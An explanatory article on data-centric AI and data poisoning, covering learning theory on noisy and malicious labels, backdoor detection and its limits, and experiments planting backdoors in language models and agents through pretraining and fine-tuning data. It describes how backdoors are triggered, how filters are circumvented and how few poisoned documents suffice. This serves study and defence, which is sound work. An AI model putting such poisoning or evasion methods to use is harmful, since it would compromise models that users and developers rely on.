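# Data-centric AI and data poisoning: whether better data makes learned systems robust to attack

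## What data-centric AI claims and what data poisoning is

In data-centric AI, developers improve a machine learning system by improving the data it learns from, and leave the model (the program that does the learning) mostly as it is. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters or adds training examples to change what the trained model does. Engineers built data-centric methods to find benign errors, which nobody introduced to manipulate the model, such as a mislabelled photograph or a web page that a crawler collected twice. How well these methods also protect against an attacker is an open question.

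### The call to improve the data

The approach owes its name and its following largely to Andrew Ng, the founding lead of the Google Brain research team, who in 2021 headed Landing AI, a company that sells visual-inspection software to manufacturers. In March of that year Ng gave an online talk on the approach and on the same day published a letter, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, built around the equation "AI systems = Code + Data". Ng argued that for decades researchers had held the data fixed, usually as a standard benchmark, and worked on the code. In many practical applications, Ng said, teams would progress faster by holding the code fixed and improving the data, especially with fewer than 10,000 examples. Ng recommended checking that labellers agree on the right answer, that the examples cover the important cases, and that developers receive fresh data from the running system.

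Ng's standard example is a steel plant, which he described in an October talk, *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (Ng, 2021). The plant had a vision system that detected 39 kinds of defect in steel sheets with 76% accuracy, and it wanted 90%. Several teams spent months trying other network designs and settings without improving accuracy. Then one Landing AI engineer worked on the data for about two weeks and raised accuracy above 90%. One of the problems was in about 30 of roughly 10,000 images, which showed specks of lubricant on the steel. Two labellers had drawn their boxes around the specks in different ways. Neither was wrong, but the model was trained on inconsistent labels. Once the engineer noticed the mismatch, the plant resolved it in two days.

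Landing AI's own case study, *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), gives compatible figures of 93% for the new system and 70% to 80% for the old one, which had done worse than the plant's human inspectors. The gain from 76% to 93% is 17 percentage points. Both accounts come from the seller of the tools, and neither describes a controlled comparison. The model was not entirely fixed either, since the engineers built a new one, though they spent less than a tenth of their time revising it. The example is a good reason to check the labels first, but it doesn't show how often doing so will help.

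Ng also gave a reason from learning theory. If some consistent rule connects the inputs to the labels, a model's error on new cases can shrink in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. If the labels are noisy, so that no rule fits them exactly, the avoidable part of the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/√*m*. Leaving constants aside, reducing that error to 1% then takes about 100 consistent examples or about 10,000 noisy ones. Careful labelling is therefore worthwhile for small datasets. With a hundred million images, engineers at the large consumer internet companies where Ng had worked could train on noisy data and let the mistakes average out.

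The idea spread quickly. Ng and colleagues ran a competition whose entrants could change only the dataset, and in December 2021 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on data-centric AI. According to Ng's report, *The NeurIPS Data-Centric AI Workshop Was Amazing!* (2021), the workshop had 100 papers and eight invited speakers, on topics from crowdsourcing to detecting wrong labels. It hardly covered attacks on data. No title in the programme that NeurIPS published mentions poisoning or backdoors, and the nearest are two contributions on machine learning for network security and one called "Natural Adversarial Objects". Titles do not reveal everything in a talk, but this many give a fair idea of what the participants thought the field was about.

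Other researchers shared Ng's view that the profession neglected its data. In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues described "data cascades", the chains of problems that follow when a team undervalues the quality of its data. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) cite that work in their survey of the field, *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, and name lower accuracy and persistent bias among the results. Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021), in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, report a common complaint from industry that research institutions put 90% of their effort into algorithms and 10% into preparing data, when, judging by how practitioners spend their time, the proportions should be reversed. Many of the techniques are much older than the name. *What Data‑Centric AI is Not*, by the Hazy Research group at Stanford, points to decades of established methods for working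 with data and says that what is new is applying them to modern models. In 2023, more than thirty adherents of the programme signed a joint paper on its past and future, *DMLR* (Oala, Maskey and colleagues).

### What the programme includes

*Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2022) defines data-centric AI as a school of thought which holds that systematically designing and engineering data is essential to building an AI system that works well at reasonable cost. Its counterpart, model-centric AI, concentrates on the type of model, its architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before training). According to an MIT course page, *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, the model-centric approach is to find the best model for a given dataset, while the data-centric approach is to find the best dataset for a given model. Both sources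 recommend using the two approaches together.

Within data-centric work, Jakubik and colleagues separate refinement ("better data") from extension ("more data"). Refinement includes correcting labels, removing faulty examples and giving more weight to rare but important ones. Extension means collecting new examples, measurements or labels. They also say developers can judge a change to the data by the model's performance, so a change that raises accuracy counts as an improvement. This is a sensible working rule, and it avoids much argument about what "quality" means. But a dataset can pass that test and still contain something harmful if the harm doesn't lower the score.

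Zha and colleagues draw the widest map, with three missions:

- *Training data development* covers everything that produces the examples a model learns from: collecting them, labelling them, cleaning and transforming them, reducing their number, and augmenting them with altered or synthetic copies.
- *Inference data development* concerns what goes into a model after training. Test sets belong here, including special ones that show how a model does on one group of people or under changed conditions, and so do the prompts that users write for language models.
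- *Data maintenance* keeps data accurate and usable over time. It includes quality checks, storage, and data valuation, which scores each example by how much it helps or harms the model.

Malicious alteration comes under the second mission, where researchers make small misleading changes to test inputs to find out where a finished model fails. This helps prepare for attackers who tamper with a model's inputs, but attackers who tamper with its training data require a different defense. A shorter paper by the same group, *Data-centric AI* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), ends with a list of open research challenges that includes bias, the lack of benchmarks, and the joint design of data and models, but not attacks on training data.

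### A modest claim and a stronger one

Ng's letter makes the modest claim that, for many practical problems, improving the data raises accuracy with less effort than improving the model. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for small datasets, but some of the evidence that supporters cite is weaker than it looks. Zha and colleagues, for example, cite the language model GPT-3, which changed little in architecture from GPT-2 but had a much larger, high-quality training set. As they acknowledge, GPT-3 also had many more weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

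Not every kind of cleaning helps. Whang and colleagues describe CleanML, a framework that tests whether standard cleaning techniques improve the models trained afterwards. These techniques often don't help, and sometimes they make the model worse. No single technique was best, and the right choice depended on the type of noise. Cleaning helps when someone directs it at the errors that hurt the model, as the steel engineers did.

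A stronger claim is that good data also makes models robust and secure. Few papers in this literature argue for it outright, but words like "reliability" suggest it. Zha and colleagues name reliability alongside quality as an aim of the shift from models to data, and they list robustness among the benefits of augmentation. Whang and colleagues write that real datasets are often "small, dirty, biased, and even poisoned", which treats poison as an extreme form of dirt. If that were right, a team that cleaned its data well enough would be safe. But the successes behind the modest claim are gains in accuracy on ordinary inputs, and many attackers have no interest in lowering that accuracy.

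### How a classifier learns and how an attack shows up

A made-up version of the steel plant illustrates the basic terms. Suppose the plant has 10,000 photographs of steel sheets, each labeled "sound" or "scratched", and wants an image classifier, a model that assigns one of these labels to any new photograph. The model learns from 8,000 of the photographs, the training set, as an algorithm adjusts its weights step by step until its answers agree with the labels. The engineers use another 1,000, the validation set, to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They leave the last 1,000, the test set, unused until the end to get an unbiased estimate of how well the model will do on new steel. If it classifies 950 of them correctly, its accuracy is 95%. This is called clean accuracy because nobody has tampered with the test photographs.

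Most teams now start with a model that has already been pretrained, meaning trained at length on a very large general collection, often text or images from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set chosen for the task. Large language models go through the same two stages. The stages differ in who can tamper with the data. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting material into a pretraining collection, whereas fine-tuning data is usually handled by fewer people, such as labellers, contractors or suppliers. Attackers can also publish a poisoned dataset for others to use. Whang and colleagues note that an owner need only post a description of a dataset for search engines to list it, and people then download the data without knowing that it is poisoned.

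Now suppose a dishonest supplier has added photographs to the training set that have a chalk mark in the corner and the label "sound". The model still learns what a scratch looks like from the other photographs, but it also learns from these that a chalk mark means "sound". The test set contains no chalk marks, so the model still gets 950 of 1,000 right. To see the damage, someone has to know about the mark and test the model on photographs of scratched sheets that carry it. If the model labels 184 out of 200 of these "sound", the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, is 92%. Security researchers report both clean accuracy and attack success rate because neither is enough to judge a model by. A model with 95% clean accuracy can have an attack success rate of 92% or nearly zero.

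### Kinds of poisoning

Attacks differ first in their aim. Some attackers want the model to fail in general. In the steel plant, clean accuracy would fall from 95% to, say, 80%, and the engineers would notice a problem even if they could not identify it. Others want to change a single prediction, such as the one for a particular defective sheet. That error would change accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on a test set of 1,000 photographs, and the sheet may not be in the test set at all. The third type of attack is the backdoor, which adds a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, such as the chalk mark. A backdoor lets the attacker choose later which inputs to affect, and it leaves clean accuracy unchanged. By Jakubik and colleagues' measure, a dataset with a well-made backdoor is therefore as good as the same dataset without one.

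Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. According to Whang and colleagues, this can be the label, the features (the content of the example itself, such as the pixels of an image) or both. The simplest method, called label flipping, changes only labels. For example, the attacker labels a photograph of a scratched sheet "sound" without altering the photograph. In the chalk-mark case, the supplier may have changed both, by marking a photograph of a scratched sheet and giving it the wrong label. Or the supplier may have marked photographs of sound sheets and given them their true label, which is called clean-label poisoning. A reviewer who compares these photographs with their labels will find no error, because the labels are correct.

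An attacker's aim and the material the attacker alters vary independently, but lists of attack types often mix the two. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, an overview for software engineers, lists label flipping, backdoors and clean-label poisoning side by side, although a backdoor can come from flipped labels or from correct ones. The distinction matters for defence because the altered material determines which data checks could find anything, and the aim determines whether the team will notice a problem from the model's performance.

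Keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect. Whang and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker never sees the victim's model. The attacker prepares the poisoned data against several substitute models presumed to be similar, and the data can then work against the real model too.

In 2026 such attempts became a form of public protest. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January, asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026) quotes the project's statement in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*: "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." A Reddit group founded in the same month, r/poisonai, had 46,000 followers by August according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), and its members' posts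 led the search engine DuckDuckGo to show users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit considers the group satire and has not acted against it. The claim appeared in AI-generated search results, as Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* on 25 June, less than three weeks after the invented date of death. A model is unlikely to have learned the claim in training that quickly, so the search tool probably fetched the posts and summarised them. The episode shows that many people are trying to poison training data, but not that they have succeeded with any model.

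### Cleaning taken to an extreme

Whang and colleagues' survey, subtitled "A Data-Centric AI Perspective", covers poisoning in the same chapter as missing values and broken database rules. They call data sanitization, the removal of suspicious examples before training, "an extreme version of data cleaning". The main technique is to find and discard outliers, examples that lie far from the rest. In the simple case they illustrate, a cluster of planted points shifts the classifier's boundary, and removing the points restores it. But a poisoned example, unlike an ordinary outlier, is designed to be hard to detect. They cite an evaluation that tested existing defences against new attacks, and they report its conclusion that no technique could adequately defend against carefully designed attacks.

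That was the position in 2021, and the attacks they discuss under this heading either lower accuracy or cause a chosen target to be misclassified. They expected attack and defence to go on evolving against each other. For data that stays faulty after cleaning, they turn to training methods that tolerate corruption, and there too they find that most defences work only against a specific type of attack. That finding does not fit their word "extreme", which suggests that sanitization is ordinary cleaning done with more rigour. An attacker who knows the sanitization tool can change the poison to evade it, which does not happen with ordinary errors such as mislabelled photographs.

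## Why chosen errors are harder to remove than random ones

Learning theorists compared accidental and deliberate errors long before anyone trained models on web data. They found that enough examples can overcome a very large share of random errors, but even a small share of errors chosen by an adversary limits accuracy, no matter how many examples there are. Both findings concern a model's overall error, which a backdoor hardly changes. Finding a backdoor is therefore a different problem, and no method can solve it in general without assumptions about the data or the attack.

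### Random errors partly cancel

The mildest kind of error is a label that is wrong by chance. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. The official sometimes misses a smuggler's stash, or blames a traveller for contraband that someone else hid in their bag. Each traveller has the same chance *η*, the noise rate, of getting the wrong label, independently of the others. They proved that if *η* is below one half, the official can get as close to the right rule as desired by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information.

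The proof compares how often candidate rules disagree with the labels. Suppose a rule is wrong about a share *d* of all cases. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, which happens at the rate *d*(1 − *η*), or when the rule is right and the label wrong, which happens at the rate (1 − *d*)*η*. The total rate of disagreement is therefore *η* + *d*(1 − 2*η*). This equals *η* for the correct rule, because *d* is zero, and is higher for any other rule when *η* is below one half, because 1 − 2*η* is then positive.

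Suppose that careless labellers at the made-up steel plant get 20% of the 8,000 training labels wrong at random. The correct rule then disagrees with about 1,600 labels, and a rule that misjudges 5% of the sheets disagrees with about 1,840. The two rules differ on only 400 photographs, where about 320 labels match the correct rule and 80 match the wrong one. Because random errors spread evenly, the true labels outnumber the false ones wherever two rules differ. The margin shrinks as the noise rises, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*η*)², where *η* is the fraction of labels that are wrong. At 40% noise, that is a factor of 25. Ng's former colleagues had datasets large enough to meet that requirement.

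There are two qualifications. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing, even for quite simple kinds of rule. The errors must also be evenly spread. Angluin and Laird give an example in which 60% of the labels are wrong for one kind of case, which makes up 10% of the data, and 48% are wrong for the other kind, which makes up the rest. Fewer than half of all the labels are wrong, yet a false rule fits them better than the true one, because it disagrees with 47.2% of them and the true rule disagrees with 49.2%. So ordinary mistakes can mislead a learner if they cluster, and an attacker can make them cluster on purpose.

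### Chosen errors add up

In 1985 Leslie Valiant proposed a harsher model called malicious noise, in which an adversary may replace a certain share of the examples with anything, changing the content as well as the label. This adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the current state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that learning to within an error of *ε* is impossible in general once the adversary controls a share *ε*/(1 + *ε*) of the examples. For an error of 5%, that share is about 4.8%.

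In their proof, the adversary makes two different truths produce the same data. Suppose the steel can have two kinds of faint mark, fine lines and smudges, and only the fine lines are scratches. Of 1,000 honest photographs labelled "scratched", 950 show obvious gouges and 50 show fine lines. The attacker adds 50 photographs of smudges, also labelled "scratched". If smudges had been the scratches instead, the attacker would have added 50 photographs of fine lines, and the 1,050 photographs would look the same. The attacker also adds photographs of fine lines labelled "sound", to match the honest ones of smudges. The learner can then only guess which marks are scratches, and a wrong guess means misclassifying 5% of the scratched sheets. More photographs don't help, because the number the attacker adds grows in proportion.

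The poison is 50 of the 1,050 photographs, which is the 4.8% in the theorem. The attacker aims all 50 at the fine lines. If 50 of the 1,000 honest photographs were mislabeled at random instead, most of the errors would fall on the gouges. Only two or three would fall on the fine lines, where the other 47 or so labels would outweigh them.

This is a worst-case result. Some data and some pair of rules defeat every learner, but a particular dataset may be easier. The limit is still close to what learners can achieve. For the finite classes of rules that Kearns and Li studied, the rule with the fewest disagreements reaches the target whenever the malicious share is below *ε*/4, or 1.25% in the example, although finding that rule may again take too long.

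Real attackers may also be able to choose which examples to corrupt, whereas Valiant's adversary gets a random selection. Theorists call the stronger version "nasty" noise and Valiant's version "malicious" noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. If an efficient learner has to cope with every possible distribution of data, nasty noise is essentially no harder. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large, given a standard cryptographic assumption. An efficient algorithm can then learn some problems well under a given rate of malicious noise, but a far lower rate of nasty noise keeps every efficient algorithm below 51% accuracy on the same problems, barely better than guessing.

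### Why overall error misses a backdoor

Suppose the dishonest supplier's chalk-marked photographs make up 1% of the training set. That is well below 4.8%, so Kearns and Li's theorem does not rule out a model with less than 5% error. The engineers may well get one, and it may still classify every chalk-marked sheet as sound.

Kearns and Li count errors only on cases drawn from the honest distribution, and they note that a learner may in effect ignore cases too rare to matter. They also let the adversary submit examples that never occur in that distribution. An adversary who wants to raise the overall error can use such examples along with other methods, but one who wants to plant a backdoor relies on them, because the model's answers on them don't count towards its error.

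Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, built a theory around this difference. In their model, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't rise with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can become vanishingly small. Whether an attack can work depends on what they call memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of regions outside the normal data where a model could give any answer and still be right on all normal inputs. A backdoor exists if and only if a trigger can move inputs into such a region. A linear classifier has memorization capacity when the data vary in only some of its input dimensions, but it has none in one setting where the data fill the whole space. An image network presumably has a great deal, because real photographs are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels.

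*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates exactly how little a backdoor changes clean accuracy in a simple case. It analyses a single artificial neuron that separates two bell-shaped clusters of points, where some points of one class carry a trigger and the wrong label. The poison makes the neuron slightly better on one clean class and slightly worse on the other. To a first approximation these effects cancel, leaving a change proportional to the square of the poisoned share. With 1% poison, the change is on the order of 0.01%, apart from constants, which is too small to notice on a test set of 1,000 photographs. Real networks are far more complicated, but experiments on them agree with this result.

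### When a trigger looks like a natural feature

If accuracy gives no warning, a defender has to look for the poison in the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues against the usual approach, borrowed from robust statistics, of treating the poison as outliers. It defines a backdoor attack as one that is effective, with a high attack success rate, and imperceptible, with clean accuracy staying about the same. Neither condition requires the poisoned examples to look unusual.

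Robust statistics offers guarantees because the analyst knows something about the honest data, such as that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, nothing distinguishes a trigger from the features that belong in the data.

To demonstrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A reviewer of the training set would see correctly labelled cats, some of them wearing hats. It is unclear whether a detector should flag these pictures, because someone might have collected similar ones in good faith.

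In another example, Khaddaj and colleagues didn't alter the training set. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object can make an ordinary model classify it as "tennis ball". Other researchers had found that antlers do the same for the class "deer" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Khaddaj and colleagues say the tennis ball is a backdoor by most definitions, although nobody planted it. This example is weaker than the one with the hat, because a picture with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball, whereas a hat is no evidence of a cat and the model links the two only because of the pictures in its training set.

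A planted hat differs from an innocent one in who put it there and why, and neither the pixels nor the labels record that. The argument therefore applies to detectors that examine only the data and the model. A record of where each photograph came from would be a different kind of evidence.

### What existing defences take for granted

If the argument is right, every working defence must rest on some assumption, whether or not its designers stated it. Khaddaj and colleagues went through the main families of defence and found four, each of which an attacker can violate:

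- *Poisoned examples stand apart inside the model.* A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before it gives an answer. Spectral and clustering filters look for poison as a separate group among these lists. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that the separation exists for a wide range of known attacks. They also showed that an attacker who knows about such filters can largely avoid it.
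- *The trigger has a certain shape or size.* Some defenders search for a small or faint pattern that changes the model's answer. A hat is neither small nor faint, and it still looks natural.
- *Poisoned examples don't help on clean inputs.* A method by Jin and colleagues looks for training examples that fail to improve accuracy on the rest of the data. It does well against many attacks, but the assumption can fail for clean-label poison, since a correctly labelled photograph may teach the model something true.
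- *The natural features that matter are common.* If every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can alter, developers can train in a way that limits the influence of anything rarer, and can even prove that small attacks will fail. Partitioned training works like this. But many useful features are rare in real data, so the proof covers only a few poisoned examples unless the developers accept a marked loss of accuracy.

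If the last assumption is false, the guarantee against small attacks still holds, but the system is less accurate, which the developers can measure. The defender may see nothing wrong when one of the other assumptions fails.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attacker's goal, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. If *g*(*k*) is the average output on those other examples after training with exactly *k* examples containing the feature, the strength at *k* is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*). For example, adding a photograph of a rare dog breed has a large effect on how well the model recognises that breed, while adding one more photograph with some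 sky in it changes very little.

An effective backdoor must be strong in this sense at some point. The trigger has no effect on the model when there are no poisoned examples and determines its output when all of them are present, so at some number in between, adding a single example must make a large difference. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature as a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the weaker one.

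To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 models per experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the dataset. They used the results to estimate how much including each training example changes a model's output on every other example. Poisoned examples should reinforce one another, so the detector searches these estimates for the group whose members have the largest combined effect on each other. An exact search is impractical, so the detector runs many quick searches from random starting points and scores each example by how often it ends up in the groups they find. The researchers then removed the top-scoring 10% of the training set and trained a new model on the rest.

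They ran eight experiments with 1.5% to 10% poison, some with wrong labels and some with correct ones. Without a defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered test images correctly. After the removal, they classified between 83% and 85% correctly in all eight experiments, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Jin and colleagues' method did slightly better on triggered images in six of the experiments and kept more clean accuracy. In the other two, both with correctly labelled poison, it reached only 82% and 71%, so the new assumption still worked where the older one was weak.

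In one experiment with 5% poison, the strongest-feature assumption failed at first. Random halves of the training set already held so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Strength separated poisoned from clean examples with a score of 60.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score rose to 99.3 when the researchers used random 30% subsets instead. An effective backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, but the defender may measure at a different number. The researchers could diagnose this because, unlike a real defender, they knew which examples were poisoned.

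In this form, the method needs 100,000 training runs, which rules it out for large models. All eight attacks followed recipes published by 2019, so none was designed to evade this detector.

### What the impossibility results leave open

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that a universal detector, one that works without knowing anything about the attack, cannot exist if the number of possible examples is infinite. For every detector, there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than random guessing, even if it has the whole training set and exact knowledge of how clean data are distributed.

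When the number of possible examples is finite, the training set the detector needs grows with the square root of that number. To be wrong at most 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the detector would need more than 10^3697. For Adult, a table of census records, the minimum is about a billion examples. It falls to around ten only for very small tables, such as the Iris flower measurements. A larger base set of trusted examples doesn't help, because these minimums apply even to a detector that has the exact clean distribution, which is the most such a set could provide.

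The theorem covers more than real attackers can do, though. Pichler and colleagues count any sufficiently different source of data as a backdoor, whether or not it would give anyone control of the model. In their worked example, the backdoor evades a detector and changes the classifier, but the attacker poisons half of the training set. An attacker who needs an effective backdoor from a small share of the data has fewer options, and Khaddaj and colleagues exploit this need for effectiveness. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. They conclude that designers must build in some knowledge of the attacker or the data, and that many published methods must therefore fail on attacks nobody has yet tried against them.

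They also complain that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, which leaves their false alarm rate unmeasured. Khaddaj and colleagues' eight main experiments all used poisoned data. On a clean dataset, a rule that always removes the top 10% would discard thousands of good examples, quite possibly those with the strongest natural feature.

Manoj and Blum proved that, in their setting, training a robust model on poisoned data is nearly the same task as finding the poison. Anyone who can filter out enough of the poison can train a model that resists the backdoor, and anyone with an algorithm that learns such a model can use it to build a filter. The proof assumes that the developer knows which kinds of trigger are possible, that these triggers never change an example's true label, that some rule fits the clean data perfectly, and that there is enough clean data. The poison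 may make up at most a third of the training set in one direction of the proof and a sixth in the other. Under similar conditions, the developer can also detect whether a training set contains a backdoor by training the model to give the right answer under every possible trigger. If no model can do this on the training data, something in the data is wrong. Knowing the possible triggers is a large assumption, and the hat shows how hard it would be to list them all.

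A more recent result favours the defender. An attacker might want a trigger condition that works like a secret key, easy for the attacker to use and impossible for anyone else to reconstruct. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker cannot plant such a condition if it reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. A training process that teaches the model to recognise the trigger can also teach it to the defender, who can recover the condition by running the same process. This requires full access to the model and as many examples as the attacker used, each correctly marked as triggering or not. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

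This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger taking effect, which a universal detector lacks. The proof doesn't include a method for getting these examples. Kaneko writes that in practice they come from red-teaming, in which testers attack the model themselves, or from analysing a past attack.

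## Whether more or better clean data resists poison by itself

Adding clean data protects a model against some attacks and barely affects others. It weakens attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because their damage depends on the poisoned share of the training set. But whether a backdoor works depends mainly on how many poisoned examples the model is trained on, and in experiments a hundredfold increase in clean data has made little difference. Some datasets are also much harder to poison than others, though the best evidence for this comes from simple models and attacks on overall accuracy.

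### Counting documents instead of percentages

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every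 combination with three random seeds.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. A rise of 50 compared with the same prompts without the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, while the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and they worked even though their share of the standard training set fell by a factor of more than 20, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

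The timing of the attack supports the same conclusion. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of the attack's progress during training. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor emerged in models of all four sizes between about 20% and 55% of the way through training. With 250, it began to emerge later, between about 45% and 75%. In both cases, it emerged after the model had seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents.

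In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more clean data, so two effects could have cancelled out. Larger models learn more from each example, which helps the attacker, while extra clean data might dilute the poison. The runs with half and double the usual data help to separate these effects because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. In those runs, the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned documents.

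Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a trigger that made it answer in German. At all three dataset sizes tested, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

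For Llama, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*) to the attack success rate, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. The success rate stays constant as the dataset grows if 0.86^*β* shrinks as fast as the logarithm of *n* rises. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies that logarithm by only 5/3, which three or four more poisoned examples offset. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may not hold outside the range they tested.

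Dilution fails because the clean data does not contradict the backdoor. At the steel plant, another 8,000 unpoisoned photographs without a chalk mark would give the model no evidence about how to classify a photograph with one. Manoj and Blum's theory had predicted this for simpler classifiers.

### What later clean training removes

Clean data has more effect when it comes after the poison. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and then continued training on clean text. The attack success rate declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. But an attacker who publishes text on the web doesn't choose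 when a model trains on it. If the poison is spread evenly through training, little clean data comes after the last of it.

Training directly against the behaviour works faster. The researchers gave the poisoned models German questions with English answers, the reverse of what the backdoor had taught them. About 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. A developer can do this without knowing the trigger, but has to know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full process that turns a pretrained model into a commercial assistant.

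### Harder behaviours and larger doses

Writing gibberish is easy to learn, and the figure of 250 poisoned documents does not hold for every backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder one, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the models as agents on clean data only. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. Even by that generous measure, 250 poisoned documents produced no successful attacks at any model size, and 2,500 documents worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

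These experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for the harder behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the same kind of trigger, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the pattern fits neither explanation. The main experiment is more reliable because it used three runs per model and trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens. In that experiment, the attack worked better on larger models, with success rising from 13% to 93% of prompts for one kind of trigger. This supports the idea that larger models learn rare associations more easily, which would offset some of the dilution when they are trained on more data.

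Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) came closer to a replication in *SilentCall*, fine-tuning an agent 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the agent learned the backdoor, although it took hundreds of them. Clean data helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the agent usually misbehaved only when the trigger was present. With fewer clean examples, it often misbehaved on ordinary requests too.

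*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, describes harmless triggers that the developers planted during pretraining for others to study. The developers used 25,600 samples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, so researchers can't use these models to find the minimum number needed.

The poisoned share of the training data matters when the attacker wants to make the model worse overall. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matching language models with and without poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. Poison raised perplexity by a relative amount of roughly *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the tokens, and *C* and *a* vary with the size of the model and the stage of training. If *a* were 2, doubling a large clean dataset without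 adding poison would roughly halve the poisoned share and cut the increase in perplexity to about a quarter.

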